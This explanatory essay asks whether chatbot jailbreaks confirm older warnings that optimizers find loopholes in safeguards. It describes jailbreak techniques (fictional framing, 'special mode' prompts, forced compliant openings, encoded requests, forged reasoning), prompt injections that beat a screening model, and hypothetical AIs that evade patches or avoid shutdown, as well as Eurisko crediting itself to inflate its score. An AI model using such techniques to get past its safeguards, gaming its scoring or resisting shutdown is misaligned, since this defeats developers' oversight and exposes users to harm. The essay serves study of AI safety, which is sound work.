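# Whether chatbot jailbreaks are evidence that optimizers find loopholes in safeguards

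## What is a jailbreak, and why was it linked to older warnings about AI?

A jailbreak is an input that makes an AI model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are any measures a developer uses to stop harmful output, such as training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts for misuse. The best-known targets of jailbreaks are chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, whose developers train them to refuse some requests, including those for help with weapons or fraud.

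Users broke ChatGPT's safeguards on the day OpenAI released it, at the end of November 2022. People have kept finding jailbreaks since then, and from 2023 search algorithms and other AI models have found them too. This looked familiar to some writers on AI risk, who had warned for years about optimizers, meaning processes that search many options for the ones that score highest on some measure. They argued that a strong enough optimizer will find the gap in almost any set of rules, and that rules imposed on a very capable AI would fail for that reason. Whether jailbreaks support this warning depends a good deal on what a jailbreak is and on who or what is searching for it.

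### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot begins as a language model, a network trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. After this first stage, called pretraining, it can continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text. It learns to refuse requests in later training. OpenAI (2022) described the steps for ChatGPT in its launch post. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, writing both the user's and the assistant's messages, and a model from the company's GPT-3.5 series learned to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers to the same message, a second model learned to predict those rankings, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot to favour answers that the second model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. When trainers rank refusals above harmful answers, RLHF also serves as safety training.

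OpenAI put a filter around the trained model that warned about or blocked certain kinds of unsafe content. A separate model that does this filtering is called a classifier. *Jailbroken* (2023), a paper by Alexander Wei and colleagues, describes the same two layers, training and filtering, across the industry, along with a third practice called red teaming. In red teaming, people attack a system with the approval of its developer or an evaluator, and the developer trains the model against the weaknesses they find.

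OpenAI warned in its launch post that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that the filter would miss some harmful content and flag some harmless content.

### What counts as a jailbreak

*Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) traces the word "jailbreak" to people who got round the restrictions on iPhones to add their own apps. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, the programmer Simon Willison had seen others using the word for chatbots (*A new AI game*, 2022). Willison thought jailbreaking was "subtly different" from prompt injection, a term Willison had coined in September 2022.

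A prompt injection occurs when an application combines its developer's trusted instructions with outside text that contains instructions of its own. An email assistant that obeys a command hidden in an incoming email is a typical case. A jailbreak targets the safeguards built into the model and doesn't require combining trusted instructions with outside text. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a short blog post, preserves Willison's wording of the distinction, and by March 2024 Willison (2024) was complaining that people kept confusing the two terms. For example, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2023), in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, used "prompt injection" for what are plainly jailbreaks. Usage has not settled since. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two standard catalogues of AI attacks, from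 OWASP and MITRE, list jailbreaking under prompt injection.

Jailbreaks also differ in reach. A universal jailbreak is one method that works on many or all forbidden requests, while a narrow one unlocks a single answer or a small family of them. This distinction mattered in June 2026, when the US government, apparently believing that someone had jailbroken Anthropic's model Fable 5, barred all foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic shut the model off for everyone to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company conceded that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, but said that thousands of hours of red teaming had found no universal one.

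Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, doubted that there had been a jailbreak. In the account that Willison quoted, Fable refused to review some insecure code for security issues but complied when researchers asked it to fix the code, and they then turned the output into test scripts by hand. Defenders want such a model to be able to fix code. The standoff lasted 18 days and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, ended with one filter tuned to block one technique. Even the basic definition of a jailbreak is therefore open to argument, because it depends on what the developer meant to forbid, and here a forbidden task and a permitted one produced much the same output.

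Researchers score an attack by its attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which it obtains an answer that a judge rates as harmful. The reported figure depends on the judge and on whether researchers count requests or individual attempts. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) took 159 harmful requests from a standard test set and generated 5,000 randomly garbled versions of each, with scrambled words and random capitals. Of these 795,000 prompts, 26,946, or about 3.4%, drew a harmful answer from a small open model. But an attacker needs only one success per request. The earlier study whose method they copied counted requests rather than attempts, and reported 89% for OpenAI's GPT-4o after 10,000 tries at each. The models differ, so the gap between 3.4% and 89% is not all due to the counting. Armstrong and colleagues used the small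 model to grade its own answers, for speed and cost, and checked the grades by eye.

An attacker can have white-box or black-box access to a model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and can calculate how a small change in the input would shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send requests and read replies, as any customer does. Everyone who jailbroke ChatGPT in its first week had only black-box access.

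### ChatGPT's first week

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2022), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, collected the first successful jailbreaks as they appeared on Twitter. The safeguards failed "almost immediately", and by the end of the day users had several working methods. Most of these kept the content of the request the same but changed how it was presented. Users asked for the forbidden material as fiction, as a poem or as an actor's lines, asked for it as an example of how an AI should not answer, or told the model it was in a special mode without its usual limits. One user got the model to list ways around safeguards like its own. Some attempts failed, including one in which the user claimed to need accurate facts for a novel.

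These jailbreaks took no technical skill. Willison made a game of asking ChatGPT for ideas for crimes, getting a refusal, and then persuading it to answer. His intuition was that nobody could fix the problem, because jailbreaking was "pretty easy the moment you apply human imagination".

OpenAI responded quickly. The LessWrong post *Testing ways to bypass ChatGPT's safety features*, written almost a week after the release, retested the known methods. When the post's author tried a trick that had worked on 4 December, ChatGPT now denied having any other mode, though the author found a way round the denial. By March 2023, according to a passage that Willison (2023) reposted, OpenAI was using one chatbot to attack another and adding the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Metz to expect "sort of a race", in which some jailbreaks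 stop working and people find new ones. OpenAI seemed content with this. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote, "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models."

On day one, Mowshowitz concluded that the exercise showed "the full futility of this type of approach". He argued that if a system has a capability, someone will find a way to use it, and "no amount of output tuning will take that capability away". One day's tweets about one product are too little evidence for a claim that strong. They show that users could still easily get at the capability after this round of training. The further claim that no amount of training could do better depends more on the idea that training teaches a model to withhold knowledge without removing it than on anything that happened that day.

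Scott Alexander's essay of December 2022, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, took the argument apart more carefully. It made three complaints about RLHF.

The first was that it doesn't work very well. Training on examples does generalize, so punishing a model for one bigoted remark makes others less likely, but each additional example helps less. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had tried to train violence out of a story-writing model, needed about 6,000 corrected examples to halve the failure rate, and clever users could still get round the training. Alexander also noted that ChatGPT could explain eloquently why an answer was wrong and then give it, which was his reply to people who had expected an intelligent AI to behave well because it would understand what its makers wanted.

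The second complaint was that the training sometimes does harm even when it works. Raters want answers that are helpful, true and inoffensive, and training the model to do better on one of these may make it fail at another. The third was that a smart enough future AI could behave well while its trainers were watching and badly afterwards, leaving RLHF with nothing to correct.

Jailbreaks are good evidence for the first complaint but hardly any for the third, since Alexander considered ChatGPT too dumb to form any such strategy. Alexander predicted that OpenAI would "probably solve its immediate PR problem", perhaps reaching the ordinary level of computer security, where an intelligence agency and a few obsessives can break in and everyone else uses the product as intended. Alexander worried about a future AI for which a single failure would be a disaster, or one that does not cooperate with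 its own correction. ChatGPT was relevant to that worry because companies had tried hard to control a chatbot and failed, and by Alexander's account the people involved admitted that they had no better technique.

### A patch and its counter-attacks

*Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2022), published on 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, proposed that a separate language model screen each request before the chatbot read it. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, co-founders of the company Aligned AI, tested this with ChatGPT as the screener. They told it to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for dire warnings about AI, and to assume that some requests came from malicious hackers. It had to answer yes or no to each request, and only a yes would let the request through. In their tests, it rejected disguised requests about burglary, tax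 fraud and drugs, and allowed a question about the time of day. They still estimated a 95% chance that someone would break this exact approach within a week.

In the comments, a reader named Aransentin got a request past the screener by adding further instructions after it, so that the screener could not tell where the user's text ended. Julian Bradshaw pointed out that the post had advised marking off the user's text clearly. Bradshaw reran the attack with a symbol in front of every line, and it failed. Aransentin then found another approach that worked.

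Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, also got texts past the screener. Gorman objected that the screener had made no mistake, because ChatGPT produced nothing dangerous when given the same text. An attack now had to get past the screener and also produce harmful output from the model behind it. Barnes then posted one that did both, though the harmful passage came from what Barnes called "raw gpt". Armstrong replied, "Excellent :-)". When another reader complained that the output was arbitrary nastiness and didn't answer a chosen question, Barnes supplied a version that did.

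These attacks on the screener were prompt injections in Willison's strict sense, because the screener worked by joining the authors' instructions to untrusted text from a user. The patch had therefore introduced a new vulnerability. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, attributed the problem to using a single channel for both unsafe input and the instructions for handling it. Armstrong suggested putting random characters around the user's text as a stopgap, but Barnes expected that a long enough input would defeat that too.

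The screener also blocked harmless requests. It rejected all four that one reader tried, including a request to retell *Beowulf* as a television theme song. Bradshaw got better results by replacing Yudkowsky with an unnamed AI researcher and no longer asking for an explanation.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea further in their 2025 work. They had the screener judge each prompt several times and blocked any prompt it called "dangerous" more than a third of the time. This stopped all 1,045 published jailbreaks from the earlier garbling study and at least 99.8% of a sample of 1,000 from their own replication. Of 250 ordinary prompts, one version of the screener blocked none and the other blocked one, a question about meeting "hot girls". These results were much better than those from December 2022. But the garbled prompts came from a search for inputs that would beat the chatbot with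 no screener, and the 2025 tests included no attacks aimed at the screener itself, like those of Barnes and Aransentin.

### Developer, model and attacker

A jailbreak gets a chatbot to give an answer that its developer has ruled out. The developer wants a model that helps with nearly everything and refuses the rest, and loses if it refuses too much or too little. Attackers' reasons vary a great deal. Alex Albert, a student who ran a website of jailbreaks, told Metz that success felt like unlocking the next level of a video game, and also used jailbreaks to get better imitations of Hemingway. Riedl used one to extract a basketball prediction. Red teamers jailbreak models with permission, and some people do want help making a weapon.

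It is harder to say what the model is trying to do, if it is trying to do anything. Training has pushed it towards answers that human raters liked, which included both helpful answers and refusals, and a jailbreak exploits the conflict between helping and refusing. In the cases from 2022, the model was not looking for a way out of its own restrictions. *AI is centralizing by default; let’s not make it worse*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that argues AI will be easy to control, describes jailbreaks as a tug-of-war between people, in which developers steer the model one way and some users steer it another.

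People who see jailbreaks as evidence for the older warnings argue that a search for loopholes beat the safeguards, and that it matters little who ran the search. Some critics reply that it matters a great deal, because a human looking for loopholes in a passive model differs too much from an AI working against its own restrictions. Others think the safeguards were so weak that we can't learn anything about strong search from their failure.

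## What did the older arguments say about optimizers and loopholes?

The older warnings rest on several separate arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and a few colleagues gave most of them their standard form in the few years up to 2018, well before ChatGPT. The arguments make different assumptions about who is searching and for what, so a single case can support one without bearing on another.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

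Suppose an AI picks whatever plan best serves its goal, and its programmers forbid that plan. Its next choice may well be the most similar plan that the prohibition doesn't cover. Yudkowsky named this the nearest unblocked strategy and described it on Arbital. The website hosted many of his articles on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

The main example in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Then its programmers give it more computing power, and it begins to find other ways to produce happiness. After each patch it gets a little smarter.

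| Round | What the AI plans | What the programmers add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give people heroin | A penalty of 100 points for giving people heroin |
| 2 | Give people cocaine | Penalties for every drug on the official list of prohibited drugs |
| 3 | Invent a happiness drug that isn't on the list | A penalty for forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| 4 | Build a separate machine that gives people heroin | The same penalty for machines in general |
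| 5 | Pay humans to give people heroin | A penalty for anyone giving such drugs without consent, with an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| 6 | Run advertisements persuading people to take heroin | A penalty for AIs that persuade people to use drugs |

The AI now goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. But it keeps getting smarter until nobody can edit it against its will. Then it thinks of altering people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates and caring for the twitching bodies afterwards.

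In Arbital's notation, the AI in round i has preferences Uᵢ, which give every outcome a score, and the highest-scoring outcome it can reach is Xᵢ. The programmers dislike Xᵢ, so they add a penalty term Pᵢ meant to cover it and everything bad near it. Under the new preferences Uᵢ₊₁, the AI's best option is acceptable for a while. Then its range of options grows, and its best option becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which is very similar to Xᵢ but differs just enough to escape Pᵢ. Each patch looks successful in testing because the AI has not yet found the option that will defeat it. Yudkowsky worried that developers under pressure to fix today's visible problems would take this kind of success as a sign of safety.

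The argument has three premises, which Arbital lists as preconditions:

1. The AI chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search in which an option close to a blocked one can meet the criterion that made the blocked one attractive.
2. The domain is rich, meaning that the blocked option has too many neighbours for anyone to be sure of having described them all.
3. The AI has no exact specification of what people value in that domain.

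The conclusion is that near-equivalents of a blocked option will keep turning up as the AI's range of options grows. This doesn't hold when one of the premises is false. In tic-tac-toe, for example, someone who forbids a program to play in the centre can check the whole board and see that no other square is nearly equivalent. Chess is too complicated to check this way, but winning is exactly defined, so nobody has to keep patching the program's criteria for a good position.

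Yudkowsky supports the third premise by claiming that human values are complicated even when the words for them are short. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very irregular shape. He infers that examples labelled "not what we meant" are unlikely to cover every way of going wrong. This forecast about machine learning could be wrong, since an AI that worked out the point of the first two patches would never reach the third round. Yudkowsky's remedy was to have an AI act only within categories of plan that people have approved, instead of doing anything they haven't yet banned.

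Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, commented under the article that he agreed with nearly all of it, but he drew a different lesson. A system that maximizes something, with an ad hoc penalty for each bad solution, looked "totally doomed" to him, so he didn't expect anyone to build one. If developers want something they can't define explicitly, he argued, they will have to build a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. He suggested that researchers who call the problem unreal may mean only that advanced AI won't be a maximizer with ad hoc penalties.

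Yudkowsky had trouble finding a proposition on which he and Christiano clearly disagreed. His best guess was that they disagreed about whether advanced AI will maximize anything over a rich space of options. He thought it would. He expected Christiano to say no and to point to approval agents, a design in which an AI does what its overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky answered that approval agents would also turn out to maximize something once someone filled in the details. He also promised to edit the article to make clear that the problem arises from maximizing over a rich domain where nobody can specify values exactly. Both men therefore accepted that the argument applies to systems that meet its preconditions, but they disagreed about which systems would meet them.

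### Eurisko and the rule changes

In the early 1980s, a real search program had to deal with patches to the rules it worked under. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had built the program, Eurisko, which varied designs, tested them in simulation and turned whatever worked into new rules of thumb. He used it to enter a tournament of the wargame Traveller, in which each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of futuristic ships, subject to more than a hundred pages of rules.

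Lenat reports in *EURISKO* that the program's fleet in the 1981 final had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. Almost all the other finalists brought about 20 large ships with one huge weapon each. Eurisko won easily. Lenat described its discoveries as "loopholes" in the rules, with little application to real naval design. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

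The organizers responded by changing the rules. Players had to keep some ships back as fuel tenders, and the 1981 fleet had used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. For 1982 the organizers made the swap slower. But *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) reports that the new rules introduced more loopholes than they removed. One let a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility, and Lenat won again.

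The self-sinking ship is a fair example of a nearest unblocked strategy, since it was another way of getting a damaged ship out of the line. The rest of the 1982 fleet is a weaker example, because most of its ships were very fast and had no armour, almost the opposite of the previous year's ships. The rule changes failed to stop the search, but much of what it found next was very different from what the organizers had blocked.

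Lenat also guided Eurisko by going through its results every morning, throwing out bad rules of thumb and rewarding good ones. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. He never released the source code, so the LessWrong post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* calls the method "somewhat of a mystery".

Eurisko also found a gap in its own scoring. The program gave each rule of thumb a worth, based partly on what the rule had helped to discover, and one new rule soon reached nearly the highest worth possible. Lenat eventually saw that whenever any part of the program made a valuable conjecture, this rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. He found tricks of this kind particularly difficult to prevent.

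### The optimizer's curse

A search can do badly even if nobody has forbidden anything. Suppose someone estimates the value of several options, with some error, and picks the one with the highest estimate. Part of that option's lead is probably due to error, so on average it will turn out worse than estimated. This is true even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest illustration, reprinted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average.

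In practice the options also differ in true value. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a post by the alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant, has a convenient set-up for this. Each option has a true value and an error, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the searcher sees only their sum, the score. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the highest of ten scores is about 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.2. Value and error contribute equally to the score, so half of that, 1.1, is error. The same calculation works for longer searches:

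| Options searched | Average error of the top scorer | Average true value of the top scorer | Average true value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

As the search gets longer, the error and the true value grow exactly as fast as each other, and the searcher always gets about 71% of what someone who could see the true values would get. A sensible searcher would halve every score to estimate the true value and would still choose the highest.

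Choosing the option with the highest estimate works out worse when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which five options are worth $10 each, with estimation errors that have a standard deviation of $2, and another five lose $20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. Someone who takes the highest estimate will choose a losing option about nine times in ten. Smith and Winkler proposed being more sceptical of high estimates, using a prior belief about how good options usually are and how much the estimates vary. This works if the prior belief is right, but a wide enough search will tend to find any flaw in it.

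Yudkowsky applied the optimizer's curse to AI and called the result Goodhart's curse. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Yudkowsky argued that if people give a powerful AI a measure that only approximates their values, and the AI searches for whatever scores highest on it, the AI will tend to choose options whose true value the measure overstates. This doesn't require ill will, because errors in the measure are one way to get a high score. A more capable AI searches more options and can find smaller flaws.

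Arbital acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which this happens. It also gives a case, credited to Garrabrant, where choosing the highest score is still the best policy, which is when the two distributions are normal and correlated. The table above is an example of this case.

### When more search stops helping

The missing condition is how common very large errors are. In a normal distribution, they are extremely rare. Of the draws at least four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach five. An option with a huge score is therefore much more likely to combine a fairly large value with a fairly large error than to have an extreme amount of either. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large errors are much less rare, and a single one can account for the whole score.

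Suppose true values are still normally distributed, but the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x. Among 10,000 options, the largest error will then typically be in the thousands, while the largest true value will be about 3.9. The option with the highest score is therefore the one with the largest error, and its true value is on average about the same as a random option's.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a LessWrong post, gives the general result for errors that are independent of true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed (strictly, subexponential, which is slightly stronger), and their tail is heavier than that of the true values by more than a linear factor, then a little selection raises the expected true value but very strong selection brings it back down to the average. If the errors have a tail lighter than an exponential's, as normal errors do, the expected true value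 keeps rising without limit. Two of the post's assumptions are that errors are independent of value and that optimization works like picking from a pool of random options. According to the post, neither is likely to hold in real life. Independence also limits the damage, because the chosen option is then never worse on average than a random one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise proved that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some discrepancy is inevitable in general-purpose AI, which makes such systems candidates for the strong form, though a discrepancy with a light enough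 tail may do little harm.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives some evidence on how heavy the tails are. In RLHF, a reward model scores answers, and developers usually penalize the trained model for straying too far from the original. The paper showed that this penalty does not solve the problem if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because some policies can get unlimited reward while being no more useful than the original model. Kwa and colleagues also measured actual reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. They warned that future sources of reward might be different, since heavy tails are common in the real world.

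So the claim that strong optimization will exploit any error implies only that a strong search will find an option with an inflated score, not that the option will be bad. It will be bad only if the measure is wildly wrong about at least some options, or if the errors are related to the true value in an unlucky way. A safeguard would meet this condition if, for instance, it judged certain harmful requests to be perfectly innocent.

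### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorted these failures into four types. Garrabrant had illustrated them with basketball in an earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*. For example, a coach might pick players by height.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting on the measure also selects for noise. For example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person probably isn't as good as the best player, who is shorter. The optimizer's curse is an example of this type. Garrabrant considered regressional Goodhart the most benign type but also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the measure and the goal are not identical.

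In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* gives a cleaner example, in which the score is a whole number from 0 to 1,000 and the true value equals the score except at 1,000, where it is 0. The two match in 1,000 of 1,001 cases, but a search for the highest score picks the one where they differ. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, notes that this type is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger.

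Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a person who notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up the sport to grow taller.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party. The coach's use of height gives would-be players a reason to lie about it. Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model of how such a party can exploit someone else's choice. The regulator, here the coach, selects on a measure that equals the regulator's goal plus an irrelevant factor X. The agent knows this and moves first, keeping only the situations where its own goal multiplied by X is high. Among these, a high X goes with a good outcome for the agent. When the regulator selects for a high measure, it also selects for a high X, which gives the agent what it wanted. Without the regulator's choice, the agent's selection might not have helped it.

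The paper distinguishes this from the case where the regulator creates the problem by offering a reward. Its example is the (possibly mythical) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* offers little defense against adversaries. Keeping the measure secret may work against people, but Garrabrant didn't expect it to work against a superintelligent AI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) examined what happens when an AI optimizes too hard against a learned reward. It described its models as unlikely to show adversarial effects because they were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately, but called it "entirely plausible" that later models would manage it.

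### Security mindset

People in computer security had long assumed that they faced an intelligent opponent. Bruce Schneier, who is associated with the phrase "security mindset", gives an example in an essay quoted on the LessWrong page *Security mindset*. SmartWater is a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. When Schneier read about it, he thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

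Yudkowsky took up the idea in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. In it, a security expert named Coral describes a system that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the system misbehave, trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe. An intelligent adversary who understands the system might find one quickly.

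When Coral's companion takes this to be a contest of wits, Coral corrects her: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Something is selecting for the rare failures, and it can search places the designer never imagined. Of the older claims, this one bears most directly on jailbreaks, because on this view the search matters more than who or what is doing it.

The argument starts from the premise that a system fails on some inputs. A search for those inputs concentrates on where they are likely to be, so good behaviour on ordinary inputs is very weak evidence of how the system will behave under attack. This is hard to dispute, but it depends on that first premise. Coral herself says that if a system has no ways to misbehave, it doesn't matter how clever the enemy is.

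The dialogue also has advice on defence. An ordinary paranoid programmer worries that someone will read the password file, so hides it, or encrypts it and hides the key. Someone with a security mindset doesn't want to rely on nobody reading the file, so stores only a one-way hash of each password, from which even the system can't recover the original. Coral doubts that hiding seven keys in seven places would help much, since an attacker who can read two of them can probably read the rest. She accepts extra layers as a fallback but wants one main defence that is supposed to work by itself.

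### The non-adversarial principle

Towards the end of the dialogue Yudkowsky applies this to AI and concludes that nobody should run a search that will hurt them if it finds something. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* turns the conclusion into a design rule: "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work that people can.)

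The older arguments start from the idea that an AI looking for a plan is running a search. If its operators disconnect it from the internet because it would misuse a connection, they are relying on its search for a way online to fail. They can never be confident that it will, because they can't list every plan that a strange or superhuman search might consider. They should therefore build an AI that doesn't look for a way online. They may still disconnect it as a fallback, just as a nuclear plant has a containment shell even though its core is designed not to melt down.

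Yudkowsky, in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, makes the same point about confining an AI to a box. He argues that designers should first think about how to make an AI that cares only about what is inside the box, rather than how many layers of shielding to put round it.

Arbital calls how to do this "a major open problem", and the main obstacle is again the nearest unblocked strategy. An AI that wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't fetch the coffee afterward. If the programmers make it want to have an off-switch, it may still want nobody to press the switch. If they make it want people to press the switch whenever they wish to, it may try to influence what they wish. Each patch leaves the AI's original reason to avoid being switched off in place, so the AI may find another way to act on it.

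This principle is about operators and their own AI. A chatbot company can't design its users not to look for loopholes, so whether the principle is relevant to jailbreaks depends on how closely an outside attacker resembles an AI working against its own safeguards.

### What counts as an instance

A case has to meet four conditions to count as an instance of any of these arguments:

1. Someone relies on a rule, filter or measure that only approximates what they want.
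2. Something searches many options and keeps the ones that do well by some criterion. A failure that someone stumbles on by accident doesn't count.
3. The options are too numerous and varied for anyone to check them all beforehand.
4. The search succeeds at a point where the rule and its purpose come apart. If there was no rule at that point, or nobody had switched it on, the case is only one of neglect.

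The separate arguments have further conditions:

- For the nearest unblocked strategy, someone must have blocked an option, and the same search, still after the same thing, must come back with a close relative that escapes the block.
- For the optimizer's curse, the error in the chosen option must grow with the number of options searched. If the case is supposed to show that searching harder makes the outcome no better or even worse, the measure must also be wildly wrong about some options.
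- For adversarial Goodhart, there must be an agent with a different goal who acts on knowledge of the measure.
- For the security-mindset argument, the system must behave well on ordinary inputs and fail on rare ones that a search can find.
- For the non-adversarial principle, the searcher must be the AI itself, looking for a way past its own operators.

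## How do people and search algorithms find jailbreaks?

People find jailbreaks by trying different ways to phrase a request, and programs find them by testing thousands of strings of text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes both as the same loop, in which the attacker proposes a prompt, scores the result, and uses the most promising attempts to make new ones. Human and automated searches differ in where the proposals come from, what counts as a good score, and how much the attacker learns from a failure.

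### Trying, voting and sharing

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted between December 2022 and December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. The prompts came from 803 user accounts. Nearly four in five of these accounts posted only one, but 28 kept at it for more than 100 days and produced nine each on average. A typical jailbreak was 555 tokens long, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

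People who shared jailbreaks online also helped select the ones that worked. On JailbreakChat, users voted a prompt up if it worked and down if it didn't, and the site listed the most popular prompts first. Someone whose own idea had failed could start from the best prompt on the list. Users could change their votes at any time, so *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats the totals as a running record of each prompt's success. The five most effective prompts that Shen and colleagues tested succeeded about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one of them had been online for more than 240 days.

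A person also sees the whole reply and can choose what to try next based on whether it was a flat refusal, a refusal over one word, or half an answer with a warning. People vary a lot in how well they use such hints. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a ten-day public contest with 217 active players, in which nearly everyone solved the easiest challenge but only a third solved the last one.

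### Why a change of framing works

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed two causes in *Jailbroken*, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

A chatbot's objectives compete because developers train it to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests. If an attacker tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement, it tends to comply because the instruction looks harmless. Refusals rarely follow such an opening in ordinary text, so the model then tends to carry on and answer. On GPT-4, this trick produced harmful answers to seven of 32 requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, compared with two when the opening was a neutral greeting. Rules against the usual wording of a refusal worked on eight requests, and reversing those rules worked on none. The numbers are small, but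 the controls suggest that the particular instructions mattered and not just the extra text.

Mismatched generalization occurs because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it hasn't been trained to refuse. For example, GPT-4 could read requests written in a standard computer encoding, and it gave harmful answers to 11 of the 32. GPT-3.5, a less capable model, mostly couldn't read them, so the same trick almost never worked on it. The paper argues that larger models and more data won't remove this problem by themselves.

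The paper used both ideas to design new attacks, and combinations of simple tricks worked best. One combination succeeded on 94% of the requests to GPT-4. This supports the two causes only indirectly, because outsiders could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models.

A more recent explanation is that models can mistake who is speaking. A chatbot reads everything as one stream of text, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and, in newer models, its own written reasoning. Hidden tags mark each part's source, and some sources are supposed to carry more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models judge the source of a passage mainly by how it sounds and often ignore its tag. They call this role confusion.

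To test this, they took 313 harmful requests and added fake reasoning written in the style of the target model's own. Six OpenAI models that had complied at most 4% of the time, even with standard jailbreaks, now complied between 17% and more than 80% of the time. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when another model rewrote the same arguments in a different style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

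Ye and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from that activity which tag a passage had. Because the passages were identical, the probe could only have learned what the tags do. Yet it rated the fake reasoning as 79% likely to be the model's own, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. Only 9% of the attempts it scored as least like real reasoning succeeded, compared with 90% of those it scored as most like it. These attempts include both the original forgeries and the rewritten ones, so part of the gap repeats the earlier result about style.

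Role confusion explains only those jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted source. An encoded request imitates nobody, and mismatched generalization accounts for it better.

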